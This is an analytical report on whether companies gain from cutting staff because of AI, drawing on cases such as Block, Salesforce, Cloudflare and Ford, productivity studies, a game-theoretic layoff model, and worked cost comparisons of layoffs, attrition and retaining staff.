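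The bank reversed the job cuts within weeks, before it had to recruit and train replacements. It did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot, and it continued to invest in AI. A union and a tribunal could make the bank defend its figures. In a workplace with neither, managers might have taken much longer to find the error, or might have used overtime to handle the extra calls and never admitted the error.

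### Ford

Ford, which news reports often mention alongside these two companies, is not clearly a case of rehiring after AI-linked layoffs. Hong writes that Ford hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers in June 2026 after AI-powered quality control had disappointed. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford had hired, promoted or brought back the engineers over the three years before it discussed the matter publicly that June. Many were former employees, but neither account says that Ford had let them go because of AI.

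Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly believed that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough. The engineers now look for possible failures before a part reaches the factory floor. Chief executive Jim Farley said the effort had saved "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars on warranties and recalls. Ford kept the AI and says it contributes to quality when experienced engineers work with it.

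## Getting returns while keeping staff

Ford's use of AI alongside experienced engineers is an example of people amplification. Gartner's survey linked this approach with higher returns, but there is little published evidence for the link.

### What people amplification involves

In *AI-driven layoffs aren’t making business sense*, Poitevin said that companies with the highest returns were planning new career paths, teaching employees to build their own AI agents and automations, and creating jobs for people who direct agents.

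An employee who builds a tool usually starts with a tedious job that no software team has had time for. For example, an accounts clerk who spends every Friday copying figures from emails into a spreadsheet can describe the job to a coding agent and get a small program that does it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its AI, Claude, includes many such cases. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers could classify about 100 pieces of software that staff had built with AI. Of these, 80% automated work that people had done by hand, and the rest replaced existing software. Keen employees can also create work for others. At one company, they flooded the IT team with AI-generated instructions, including a set seven pages long.

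People who direct AI agents give them work, check the results and take over what the agents can't handle. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a trial of this in Alibaba's customer service. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 workers supervised an AI agent in the chats that suited it and handled their other chats themselves. Alibaba paid them for the suitable chats whether or not the agent did the work, so they had no financial reason to keep chats from it.

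One person can direct only so many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even nontechnical employees half their week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and the company has to pay for that work too.

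When AI speeds up one step of a process, the next step often needs more people. If programmers produce code twice as fast, for instance, unreviewed code piles up. Some of the companies Anthropic interviewed moved employees to code review, sales decisions and other work that AI could not do well enough.

A company can keep all its current employees and still end up with fewer jobs. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes Anthropic's interviews with 58 companies. Two-thirds were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because a position was eliminated. Many had also cut back on contractors. The companies were Anthropic customers chosen for variety, so these shares may not hold for companies in general. Hiring less is easier on current staff, but it can leave a company short of experienced people later. One company decided it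 could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. But junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries.

### How saved time becomes a return

Suppose AI saves a salesperson five hours a week. The company still pays the same salary, so it gains nothing until someone puts those hours to use. The time can go toward more output that customers pay for, or better quality that brings in money or prevents losses. It can also reduce other spending, such as overtime or contractors' fees.

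Gartner says teams that use AI save five hours per person per week, but that employees tend to spend most of the saved time on work of little value. It also found that productivity gains from AI were no higher than those from other technologies.

Suppose 20 salespeople each save five hours a week for 46 weeks, or 4,600 hours in all. The AI costs $50,000 a year, including training. Every 20 extra hours they spend with customers lead to one more sale, which adds $1,000 to profit before the cost of the AI.

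| Share of saved time spent selling | Extra sales | Gain before the cost of the AI | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 230 | $230,000 | 360% |
| 40% | 92 | $92,000 | 84% |
| 20% | 46 | $46,000 | −8% |

If the salespeople cost $60 an hour, a manager who multiplies hours saved by pay would value the AI at $276,000 in all three cases. Gartner's "most" could mean that 60% of the saved time goes to low-value work, or 80%. In this example, the AI is a good investment at 60% but loses money at 80%.

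Some of the time AI saves is hard to use because it comes in small pieces, such as ten minutes after each call. In other cases, a later step can't keep up. If a marketing team drafts twice as many campaigns but the legal department still approves only five a week, the company can't run more than five.

The time AI saves also varies widely between employees, which an average doesn't show. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults. Most workers did not use AI regularly, and the 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If the sales team resembled this workforce, about two of its 20 members would have most of the spare time. Their manager would do better to agree with those two on how to use that time than to raise everyone's sales target.

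Companies may also be training the wrong people. In a survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, Gartner (2026) found that 73% of highly productive AI users were managers or executives. Gartner says that the employees below them do most of the work that AI could automate but often get too little support.

To find out whether saved time has become a return, a company has to measure results as well as hours. Gartner suggests measures such as the share of sales inquiries that end in a purchase, the average value of a contract, on-time deliveries and spending with suppliers. The company should also track Poitevin's time to market, which is the time from starting a product to selling it, and labor cost, because people have to check the AI's work. To avoid mistaking a good sales season for a return on AI, it should record these figures before it introduces the AI and, if possible,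 give the AI to some teams later than others.

### Experiments with AI at work

In a randomized field experiment, a real company's employees or customers are randomly assigned to get the AI or go without it. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference between their results is probably due to the AI. Gartner's survey did not use random assignment.

In the best-known study of employees working with AI, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,200 customer support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. The study was not randomized. Although it appeared in a journal in 2025, it is now mainly of historical interest because its data come from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

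*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a more recent experiment at Alibaba, which tested whether AI assistance improves service as well as speed. Agents with AI worked faster and got better customer ratings, but customers had to contact the company again about as often as before, and each repeat contact uses up some of the time AI saved. Service from some of the best agents also got worse. A company that looked only at ratings would have missed both problems.

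The benefit may also depend on how much of a task people hand over to AI. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people who used AI for parts of a task worked 24.3% faster than people without it. Those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its work. But people chose how to use AI, and those who handed over whole tasks tended to have less expertise. AI agents have also improved so much since 2025 that the slowdown may no longer occur.

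*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured sales instead of speed in seven randomized experiments at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. The retailer kept prices and other inputs the same. The largest gain, 16.3%, came from a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought. AI that improved searches or wrote product descriptions typically raised sales by 2% to 3%, while one use in advertising had no detectable effect. Customers did not return more products or give lower ratings.

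Without the chatbot, customers had no live help before buying, so the AI added a service without replacing any employees. Other companies can look for useful work that is too expensive for people to do. The gains are in sales, however, and the retailer would have to subtract the cost of the goods and the AI to find its profit. One of the researchers worked for the retailer during the project, and two others were its consultants.

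### Company results without job cuts

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the closest thing to a trial of people amplification. All 515 fast-growing startups in the experiment got access to leading AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business topics. Because every startup had the technology, the experiment measured the benefit of learning where to use it.

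The startups that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, completed 12% more tasks, and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, but their demand for labor did not change.

The revenue figure is less impressive for a typical company because the gains were concentrated among the most successful tenth. Suppose ten startups would each have earned $10,000. If one earns $100,000 instead and the other nine earn the same as before, average revenue is 1.9 times as high. The amounts can also be small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week program. A company with $1 billion in revenue can't expect case studies to double it. The 12% increase in completed tasks is probably a better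 guide to what most of the startups gained.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of AI on established companies by matching European companies with similar American ones. It finds that adopting AI raised labor productivity by an average of 4% in the short run without changing employment. Medium-sized and large companies gained most, and the benefit depended partly on spending on training, software and data. The size of the gain is uncertain, because 4% is far more than the 0.29% that executives reported in the four-country survey, even allowing for the firms in that survey that did not use AI.

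Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, reports that employment at the heaviest adopters of AI rose by about 10% in their first two years of using it. This may be because growing companies have more money for both AI and new employees.

These studies are good evidence that AI can improve a company's results without layoffs. None compares companies that kept their staff with similar companies that laid people off, so they can't show which choice earns more.

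Other evidence suggests that companies can do well with fewer people. Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, two of the researchers behind the startup trial, found that companies built around AI employ about 25% fewer workers than their peers and have similar or higher valuations. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* describes the research, which began with nearly 2,900 startups. Building a company with a small staff differs from shrinking a large one because nobody leaves and takes knowledge with them. But an older company that keeps everyone may have to compete with a newer one with a much smaller payroll.

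### The claim that 79% of AI use is augmentation

Black Enterprise doesn't name the study behind this figure, but it is almost certainly *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026), which reported 78.7% a month earlier. The study used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude for 3,364 work tasks.

Anthropic sorts this use into five patterns. It counts three as augmentation: learning about something, having Claude check one's work, and improving a piece of work together step by step. It counts the other two as automation. The user either hands over the whole task or, in what is called a feedback loop, reports problems such as error messages while Claude does the task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) groups the patterns the same way.

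Jadhav and Danve counted feedback loops, which made up 32.5% of the interactions, as augmentation. Anthropic counts them as automation. Under its definition, augmentation falls from 78.7% to 46.2% of the interactions, and automation becomes the larger group.

Anthropic's figures also vary with who is using Claude. On its website, 52% of work use was augmentation, down from 57% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Companies that build Claude into their own software mostly delegate whole tasks to it. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and Tamkin, 2025) found that 77% of this use was automation and only 12% was augmentation. Google, by contrast, found that less than 10% of work interactions with its AI fully automated a task, according to PYMNTS's *Global Studies Show Companies Use AI for Collaboration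 Not Automation*.

Even a perfectly measured share would not indicate profit, because it counts interactions regardless of their value. An employee who asks AI forty times to polish a presentation adds forty cases of augmentation and perhaps no revenue, while an automated check that catches one duplicate payment of $50,000 adds a single case of automation. Automating a task also doesn't always threaten a job, because it may be a task that nobody had time to do before.

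### If customers don't want more

Extra output is worthless if nobody buys it. Suppose AI lets each of a company's 100 programmers produce 25% more software. If customers want only as much as before, 80 programmers can produce all of it.

Torsten Slok's reply, which Angelo reports, is the Jevons paradox: lower prices may bring in enough extra orders to save the jobs. How many orders that takes depends on the gain in productivity. If output per employee rises by *g* and the amount customers buy rises by *d*, then

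employees needed afterwards = employees needed before × (1 + *d*) / (1 + *g*).

The number of jobs grows only if *d* is larger than *g*. In the table, *g* is 25% and, for simplicity, labor is the company's only cost. The company passes its lower labor cost on to customers by cutting its price by 20%.

| Increase in the amount customers buy | Programmers needed | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | −20% |
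| 12% | 90 | −10% |
| 25% | 100 | 0% |
| 50% | 120 | +20% |

If demand grows by 25%, the company can keep all 100 programmers, but its revenue and payroll stay the same and it also has to pay for the AI. Because customers get the whole saving, the Jevons paradox can save jobs without giving the company a return, unless demand grows by more than 25% or the company can keep part of the saving.

Most companies also have costs that AI doesn't reduce. If labor is only half of a company's costs, the same productivity gain lets it cut its price by 10% instead of 20%. Customers would still have to buy 25% more for the company to need all 100 programmers, and the smaller price cut makes that less likely.

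A company can grow even if its market doesn't, by offering lower prices or better service to win customers from competitors, at least until those competitors use the same AI.

There is some evidence that demand has grown so far. In research reported by ProMarket, Christos Makridis and Andrew Johnston found that production, employment and wages were rising in industries exposed to generative AI. Most of the additional revenue from AI went to profits, so companies in these industries did not have to pass on all of their gains. These trends may not continue as AI improves. Customers may take years to find new uses for cheaper software, and a company has to keep paying its programmers in the meantime.

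Managers can look for unmet demand before they decide what to do with saved time. A software company with a two-year list of features that customers have asked for and would pay for can use its programmers' spare hours at once. An insurer's claims department has no such list, so its return would have to come from fewer wrong payments, lower spending on outside contractors, or transfers to departments short of staff.

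## When cutting staff can pay

The case for cutting staff is strongest in a department like the insurer's claims office, where customers don't want more of what the staff produce. If AI takes over a third of the work there, an insurer that keeps everyone pays for hours it cannot use, and a competitor with a smaller payroll can charge less. Cutting jobs saves the salaries every year, whereas people amplification pays only if managers find a profitable use for the spare time. Attrition also lowers the payroll, but the people who resign may not be the ones whose work AI has taken over.

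### Four conditions

Replacing employees with AI should pay when all of these are true:

1. The AI already does the task at acceptable quality.
2. Its errors are cheap, or someone catches them in time.
3. Demand for the output is limited.
4. The cut matches the work that AI has removed.

A company can judge an AI's quality only by testing it on the company's own work, including the awkward cases and the busiest days. The standard is its employees' performance, which is usually imperfect. If staff settle 85% of requests at the first attempt and the AI settles 84%, the AI is good enough for most purposes. But an average can hide poor service to a group of customers, as Klarna found with complex cases.

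The cost of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose an AI system saves $4 per request but gets 2% more requests wrong than the employees did. If a mistake costs $50, the extra mistakes cost $1 per request and the company still saves $3. At $500 per mistake, they cost $10 per request and the company loses $6. But if an employee can check each answer for $1 and catch nine in ten of the extra mistakes, the remaining ones cost $1 per request and the company saves $2. Checking works best where it is much quicker than doing the work, as when a clerk compares an invoice with an order.

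Limited demand matters because a company that can sell more has a use for its staff. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) explores this by simulating a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms. AI systems apply for the same jobs as people and cost 70% of a human wage. A firm dismisses a person if a capable AI is available and would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. The simulation varies the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

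| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment caused by AI | Dismissals per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 points | 22 |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 22 |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 14 |
| 8 | 0.3 points | 9 |

AI ends up with about a third of the jobs in every row. Where customers respond strongly to lower prices, the firms create enough new positions to keep nearly as many people as before. The settings are invented, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to predict a real market. The simulation also leaves out elasticities below 1. The claims office belongs in that range, because people don't have more accidents when claims are cheaper to process.

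Managers can easily cut too many jobs, because AI tends to handle the easy requests first. If AI resolves 40 of every 100 requests, and those 40 used to take five minutes each while the other 60 take fifteen, it has removed 200 of 1,100 minutes, or 18% of the work. A manager who dismisses 40 of 100 agents because AI resolves 40% of requests has cut more than twice as many jobs as the reduction in work justifies. Commonwealth Bank made a similar mistake when it cut 45 jobs because of a fall in calls equal to about ten people's work.

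### How AI agents have improved since the survey

AI can now do some tasks that it could not do well enough when executives answered Gartner's survey in the third quarter of 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In August 2025, it estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, would succeed half the time at tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a day means eight hours, that is at least 3.5 times as long, though the comparison is rough because the later figure doesn't come from the same test.

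Replacing staff becomes more practical as agents become able to handle longer tasks. If an agent can manage only two hours of work, someone has to divide a project into pieces and fit the results together. An agent that can manage a whole day's work needs far less of this help. But an agent that succeeds half the time can't replace an employee unless its failures are easy to spot. Failures are unusually easy to spot in software because programmers can run automatic tests on the code. Pension advice can't be tested this way, and an agent's mistakes may not come to light for years.

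Better models therefore help most with quality. They don't limit demand, and they don't stop a manager from confusing requests with hours.

### Call center employment

Employment figures offer some evidence that AI has begun to replace call center workers. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries about when AI chatbots spread. That timing is consistent with replacement by AI but doesn't rule out other causes, such as companies moving the work abroad or customers using websites instead of the phone.

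A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is less than 2% a year. Call centers usually lose far more people than that through resignations, so the industry as a whole could have shrunk this much by hiring less.

The Philippines, one of the world's main call center locations, is a counterexample. Its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association figure reported by The Straits Times in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Employment in the industry could still be falling worldwide, because companies in rich countries may be sending more of the remaining work to the Philippines. The figure also includes office work other than answering calls.

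The Philippine figures are a reason to compare AI with moving jobs abroad as well as with current staff, which boards may overlook. If AI would save $30,000 per job compared with current staff, and moving the job abroad would save $25,000, AI's advantage over the best alternative is only $5,000.

### Block

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, is the best example so far of a company that cut deeply and went on to do well. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated February 26, chief executive Jack Dorsey announced a cut from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He explained that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools "can do more and do it better" (Fortune, 2026).

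The next table combines figures from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) with third-quarter results from *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) and other news reports. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells. Adjusted operating income also subtracts running costs, including pay, but leaves out items that Block treats as exceptional, such as restructuring charges.

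| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth from a year earlier | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $2,662 million | 18% | $480 million |
| Q4 2025 | $2,872 million | 24% | $588 million |
| Q1 2026 (layoffs announced) | $2,909 million | 27% | $728 million |
| Q2 2026 | $3,166 million | 25% | $864 million |
| Q3 2026 | $3,240 million | 22% | $923 million |

Block's adjusted operating income nearly doubled in a year, and losing 4,000 people did not visibly stop its growth. These results are strong evidence against the view that deep cuts always backfire. But growth had already reached 24% before the layoffs, so most of the improvement in gross profit probably had other causes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the strong third quarter almost entirely to Cash App's lending, with consumer loans up 40% to $19 billion.

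The published figures allow a rough split of the $443 million increase in quarterly adjusted operating income. Shaju and Srivastava report that losses on loans and payments rose 65.6% to $601.7 million, so they must have been about $363 million a year earlier. The remainder is the change in all other costs.

| Change between Q3 2025 and Q3 2026 | Effect on adjusted operating income |
|---|---|
| Higher gross profit | +$578 million |
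| Higher losses on loans and payments | −$238 million |
| Lower costs of all other kinds | +$103 million |
| Total | +$443 million |

Lower costs therefore account for less than a quarter of the increase. The payroll saving may be larger, since higher spending elsewhere could have offset part of it. Block projects that the February cuts will save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert that draws on Business Insider. That would be $200 million to $225 million a quarter, or about half of the increase. The same article puts the restructuring charges at $495 million through September. At the projected rate, Block would recover them in about seven months, provided that it doesn't lose business because of the smaller staff.

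Block's profits look less impressive under standard accounting rules, which include exceptional items. It had an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter of 2026, and its second-quarter operating income fell to $447 million from $484 million a year earlier. In the third quarter, it recorded a $229.7 million gain because its bitcoin rose in value, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese article, but that gain was unrelated to AI or staffing.

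Gross profit per employee is the figure that makes the cut look best. Fortune (2026) reported in March that it had risen from $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and that Block expected about $2 million for 2026. Block now forecasts gross profit of $12.63 billion for the year, which is $2.1 million each for 6,000 people. Divided among 10,000, it would still be nearly $1.3 million each, so most of the expected rise from 2025 comes from the smaller headcount.

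The evidence that AI took over some programming is stronger. Fortune reported a 40% rise in output per engineer since September 2025. Block (2026) wrote in its next letter to shareholders that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its working code in mid-April as in January. By June, AI agents were helping to write and review nearly all such changes. But the number of changes is a poor measure of their value, and the layoffs happened during this period, so the average could have risen partly because less active engineers left. The increase also doesn't explain cuts outside engineering.

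Block spent about $80 million less on product development in the quarter, a fall of 11%, while its gross profit rose. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), another Taiwanese article, treats this as proof that AI is making up for the staff cuts. But the figures don't show who did the work, or whether the company simply stopped doing some of it.

Earlier over-hiring is a strong rival explanation. Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown far faster than its business. By March 2025 it had cut about 1,900 jobs in two rounds. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune, "I don't think this is about bloat." But in December, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), Dorsey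 attributed the layoffs to a chain of command that slowed information and to a model with fewer managers. AI may have made that model possible, but a company can remove layers of management without AI.

Harm to the service would be harder to see than the savings. Losses on loans and payments grew faster than lending did. Block's large staff cuts could be the reason, but so could new kinds of loans, and Ahuja says that customers are repaying well. On November 4, Block told more employees, including some in customer operations and risk operations, that it was eliminating their jobs. It has not disclosed how many. Dorsey had justified the size of the February cut by arguing that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale", so Block now faces the damage to morale that he wanted to avoid.

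Block's shares rose 61%, from a close of $54.53 on the day it announced the layoffs to $87.63 on November 4. The first jump, to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, came with news of strong results as well as the layoffs. SmartArena's *Block* (2026), a Slovak summary of the third-quarter results, warns that no single event reliably explains the 15.3% gain on November 4. Strong lending would probably have lifted the shares even if Block had kept everyone.

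On this evidence, Block's February cut will probably pay for itself. The case for crediting AI is weaker, because Block may have had thousands more people than it needed before its AI agents could do much.

### Salesforce

Salesforce cut a much smaller share of its workforce, in a department where AI plausibly did the work. In September 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling many customer conversations. Salesforce said at the time that it had moved hundreds of these people into other jobs and no longer needed to fill some vacancies. Support jobs therefore fell by about 4,000, but fewer people than that lost their employment.

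The effect is too small to find in the company's overall results. If each job cost $100,000 a year, probably a high estimate for support staff around the world, the cut would save $400 million, or about 1% of Salesforce's annual revenue of roughly $40 billion. A good or bad year for sales would easily hide the effect on profit or revenue per employee. The cut is also too small to explain much of the later fall in Salesforce's shares.

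Someone judging the cut would learn more from the support department's records, such as how often customers have to write again and how many cancel after a bad answer. Salesforce also sells the AI agents that it credits with the work, so Benioff's account is also advertising for them. Independent figures on service quality would be more useful than the headcount or the share price.

IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) reported another round of layoffs in August and mentioned Benioff's remark about needing fewer "heads". A cut of 133 jobs is almost no evidence of whether the much larger reduction in support worked.

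### Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, cut about 1,100 jobs and also linked the decision to AI. After the cuts, revenue for the third quarter of 2026 rose 39% to $782.5 million, the fastest growth in nearly four years, according to MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026). The article attributes this growth to demand for protection against AI-driven threats, so AI helped Cloudflare's business, but not by replacing its staff.

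Profits are less clear. dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reports that the company's net loss widened to $34.1 million. 东方财富网's *Cloudflare第三季度总营收同比增长39%* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, gives an operating loss of $67.9 million under standard accounting rules and an adjusted operating profit of $137.1 million. The $205 million difference consists of costs that Cloudflare excludes from the adjusted figure. A supporter of the layoffs could correctly cite the adjusted profit, and a critic could correctly cite the operating loss.

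By a rough calculation, the cut could explain little of the growth. Cloudflare's revenue rose by about $220 million from the same quarter of 2025. If the 1,100 employees each cost $200,000 a year, cutting them would save $55 million a quarter, which would lower costs rather than raise revenue. With the same number of employees as a year earlier, Cloudflare's revenue per employee would still have risen 39%.

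Cloudflare's shares had gained 24% in 2026 by the close on November 5, according to 钛媒体's *Cloudflare第三季度总营收同比增长39%，上调全年利润预期* (2026), and rose further that evening after the third-quarter results. The results suggest that the layoffs did no obvious damage to a business with booming demand. But a company also has the best alternative uses for its people when demand is booming, so Cloudflare might have grown even faster if it had moved some of the 1,100 people it laid off into other roles.

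### The AI Layoff Trap

A cut can pay for each company that makes it and still leave all of them worse off, because employees are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) turns this old worry into a mathematical model of *N* identical firms in one industry. Each firm decides once, at the same time as the others, what share of its jobs to give to AI. Every firm knows exactly how layoffs will affect spending.

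Replacing an employee who earns *w* with AI that costs *c* saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The employee used to spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. New work or benefits replace a share *η* of the lost income. The industry's lost sales per replaced job are therefore

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

Each firm bears only one *N*th of this loss, since the customers' money would have been spread across all the firms. If a firm automates a share *a* of its jobs and the industry's average is *ā*, its profit per job changes by

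*s* × *a* − *ℓ* × *ā* − (*k*/2) × *a*².

The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business, which grows as the firm moves on to harder tasks. The number *k* sets how fast it grows.

A firm deciding alone keeps automating until the next job no longer adds to its own profit, which happens at *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at *a* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. (Both shares have to lie between 0 and 1.) The gap between the two is

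*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

It is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competitors.

In one of the paper's illustrations, AI costs 30% of a wage, employees spend half of their income on the industry's products, and 30% of lost income is replaced. With seven firms and *k* equal to the wage, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although their combined profit would be highest at 35%. At a wage of $100,000, automating 65% of jobs raises profit by $1,625 per original job, compared with $6,125 at 35%. The firms still earn more than they would without automating, but competition costs them almost three-quarters of the possible gain.

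Firms can also end up with less profit than they started with if AI is easy to install (*k* is zero) and the lost sales exceed the saving. Suppose ten firms pay a wage of $100,000 and AI costs $60,000, so each replaced job saves $40,000. If employees spend 80% of their income on the industry's products and 30% of lost income is replaced, the industry loses $56,000 in sales per replaced job, or $5,600 per firm. The table gives one firm's change in profit per job.

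| | The other nine keep their staff | The other nine replace their staff |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | $0 | −$50,400 |
| This firm replaces its staff | +$34,400 | −$16,000 |

The firm is $34,400 better off if it replaces its staff, whatever the others do. All ten therefore do so, and each loses $16,000 per job. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining and profit-sharing can shrink the problem, and that a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss it causes other firms, would remove it. In this example, the tax would be $50,400. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm also automates to take customers from the rest, and these gains cancel out when all do it.

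The algebra is sound, but the result depends on assumptions that the paper doesn't test. The most important is the share of income that employees spend on their own industry's products. Shares of 50% or 80% are far too high for any real industry. If call center staff spent 2% of their income on the products of the companies they serve, the lost sales in the example would be $1,400 per job, and the ten firms would still gain $38,600 per job if they all replaced their staff. Spending shares as high as 50% or 80% make sense only for the economy as a whole, where layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. The paper argues that a model with many industries would therefore show a larger problem. That problem would also require layoffs on a vast scale, and the AI-attributed cuts announced in the United States in 2026 come to less than 0.1% of the country's jobs. The paper accepts that displacement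 has not reached the necessary scale.

The basic model also leaves out some spending. What firms pay for AI becomes income for chipmakers, builders and power companies, whose employees spend it, but the model doesn't include any rise in that spending when firms automate. Owners in the model don't spend their extra profits in the industry either. In a version where they do, the gap narrows, but it closes only if they spend enough of the savings.

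Output is also the same whether firms use AI or people, so lower costs can't bring in more customers the way they do in the Jevons paradox. When spending falls, prices fall too, and part of what firms lose goes to their customers, who get the same goods for less money.

Finally, the basic model assumes that AI does every task as well as the person it replaces. The paper cites Block and Salesforce as examples of replacement, based on their chief executives' statements, but Block's record shows how much other factors can contribute to such a cut.

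In the model, a company that alone holds back from cutting staff does worse than one that joins in, so a single company may still have reason to cut. But a savings forecast deserves distrust if it assumes today's prices and sales will hold while every competitor makes the same cut.

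## Calculating whether a planned cut pays

A company planning an AI-linked layoff should compare it with other ways to use the same AI. The example below is invented, and a manager would replace its figures with the company's own.

A customer service team has 100 employees, who each cost $80,000 a year. Fifteen leave each year, spread evenly, and the company normally replaces them. It can now buy an AI system for $800,000 a year that does 30% of the team's work. It considers three plans over two years:

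- **Layoff:** dismiss 30 people at the start, with $20,000 in severance each.
- **Attrition:** dismiss nobody, but stop replacing people who leave.
- **Keeping everyone:** replace leavers as usual and find other work for the time the AI frees.

Each result is a gain or loss compared with carrying on without the AI.

### The layoff

| Item | Calculation | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll saved | 30 × $80,000 × 2 | +$4.8 million |
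| AI | $800,000 × 2 | −$1.6 million |
| Severance | 30 × $20,000 | −$0.6 million |
| Net gain | | $2.6 million |

Now suppose that the company has to refill some of the jobs after one year. It pays each new employee $100,000 a year, an increase within the 20% to 35% range reported for reopened jobs, and spends $30,000 on hiring and training. Each refilled job therefore costs $130,000 by the end of the second year, and refilling all 30 would cost $3.9 million. If the company refills a share *r* of the jobs, the net gain in millions of dollars is

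2.6 − 3.9 × *r*.

| Jobs refilled | Share (*r*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $2.6 million |
| 9 | 30% | $1.43 million |
| 14 | 47% | $0.78 million |
| 20 | 67% | $0 |

The 30% row matches Gartner's rehiring forecast for 2029, but a careful manager would try several values.

### Attrition and keeping everyone

Under attrition, the team has no vacancies at the start, 15 after one year and 30 after two. On average it is 15 people smaller, so the company saves 15 × $80,000 × 2, or $2.4 million. The AI costs $1.6 million, so the net gain is $0.8 million. That is much less than the company would gain from a layoff with no rehiring, but more than it would gain from a layoff if it refilled over 46% of the jobs.

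If the company keeps everyone, the AI frees 30 people's time, which costs $4.8 million over two years. Suppose that employees turn a share *u* of that time into output worth what the time cost. The net gain in millions is

4.8 × *u* − 1.6.

The company breaks even if employees put a third of the time they save to good use. At 63%, it gains as much as it would from a layoff followed by 30% rehiring. At 100%, it gains $3.2 million, more than from any layoff in the example, because it pays no severance. But if employees spend most of the saved time on low-value work, as Gartner has found, *u* is below 50% and even attrition pays better.

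### Budget room in numbers

The layoff frees $4.8 million in the budget even if the AI does nothing. Suppose the AI fails completely, but customers happen to send 30% fewer requests, so 70 people can handle them.

| | AI does 30% of the work | AI does nothing and requests fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain after severance and the cost of the AI | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Net gain if the company had not bought the AI | $0 (it needs all 100 people) | $4.2 million (it lets 30 people go anyway) |
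| Difference due to the AI | +$2.6 million | −$1.6 million |

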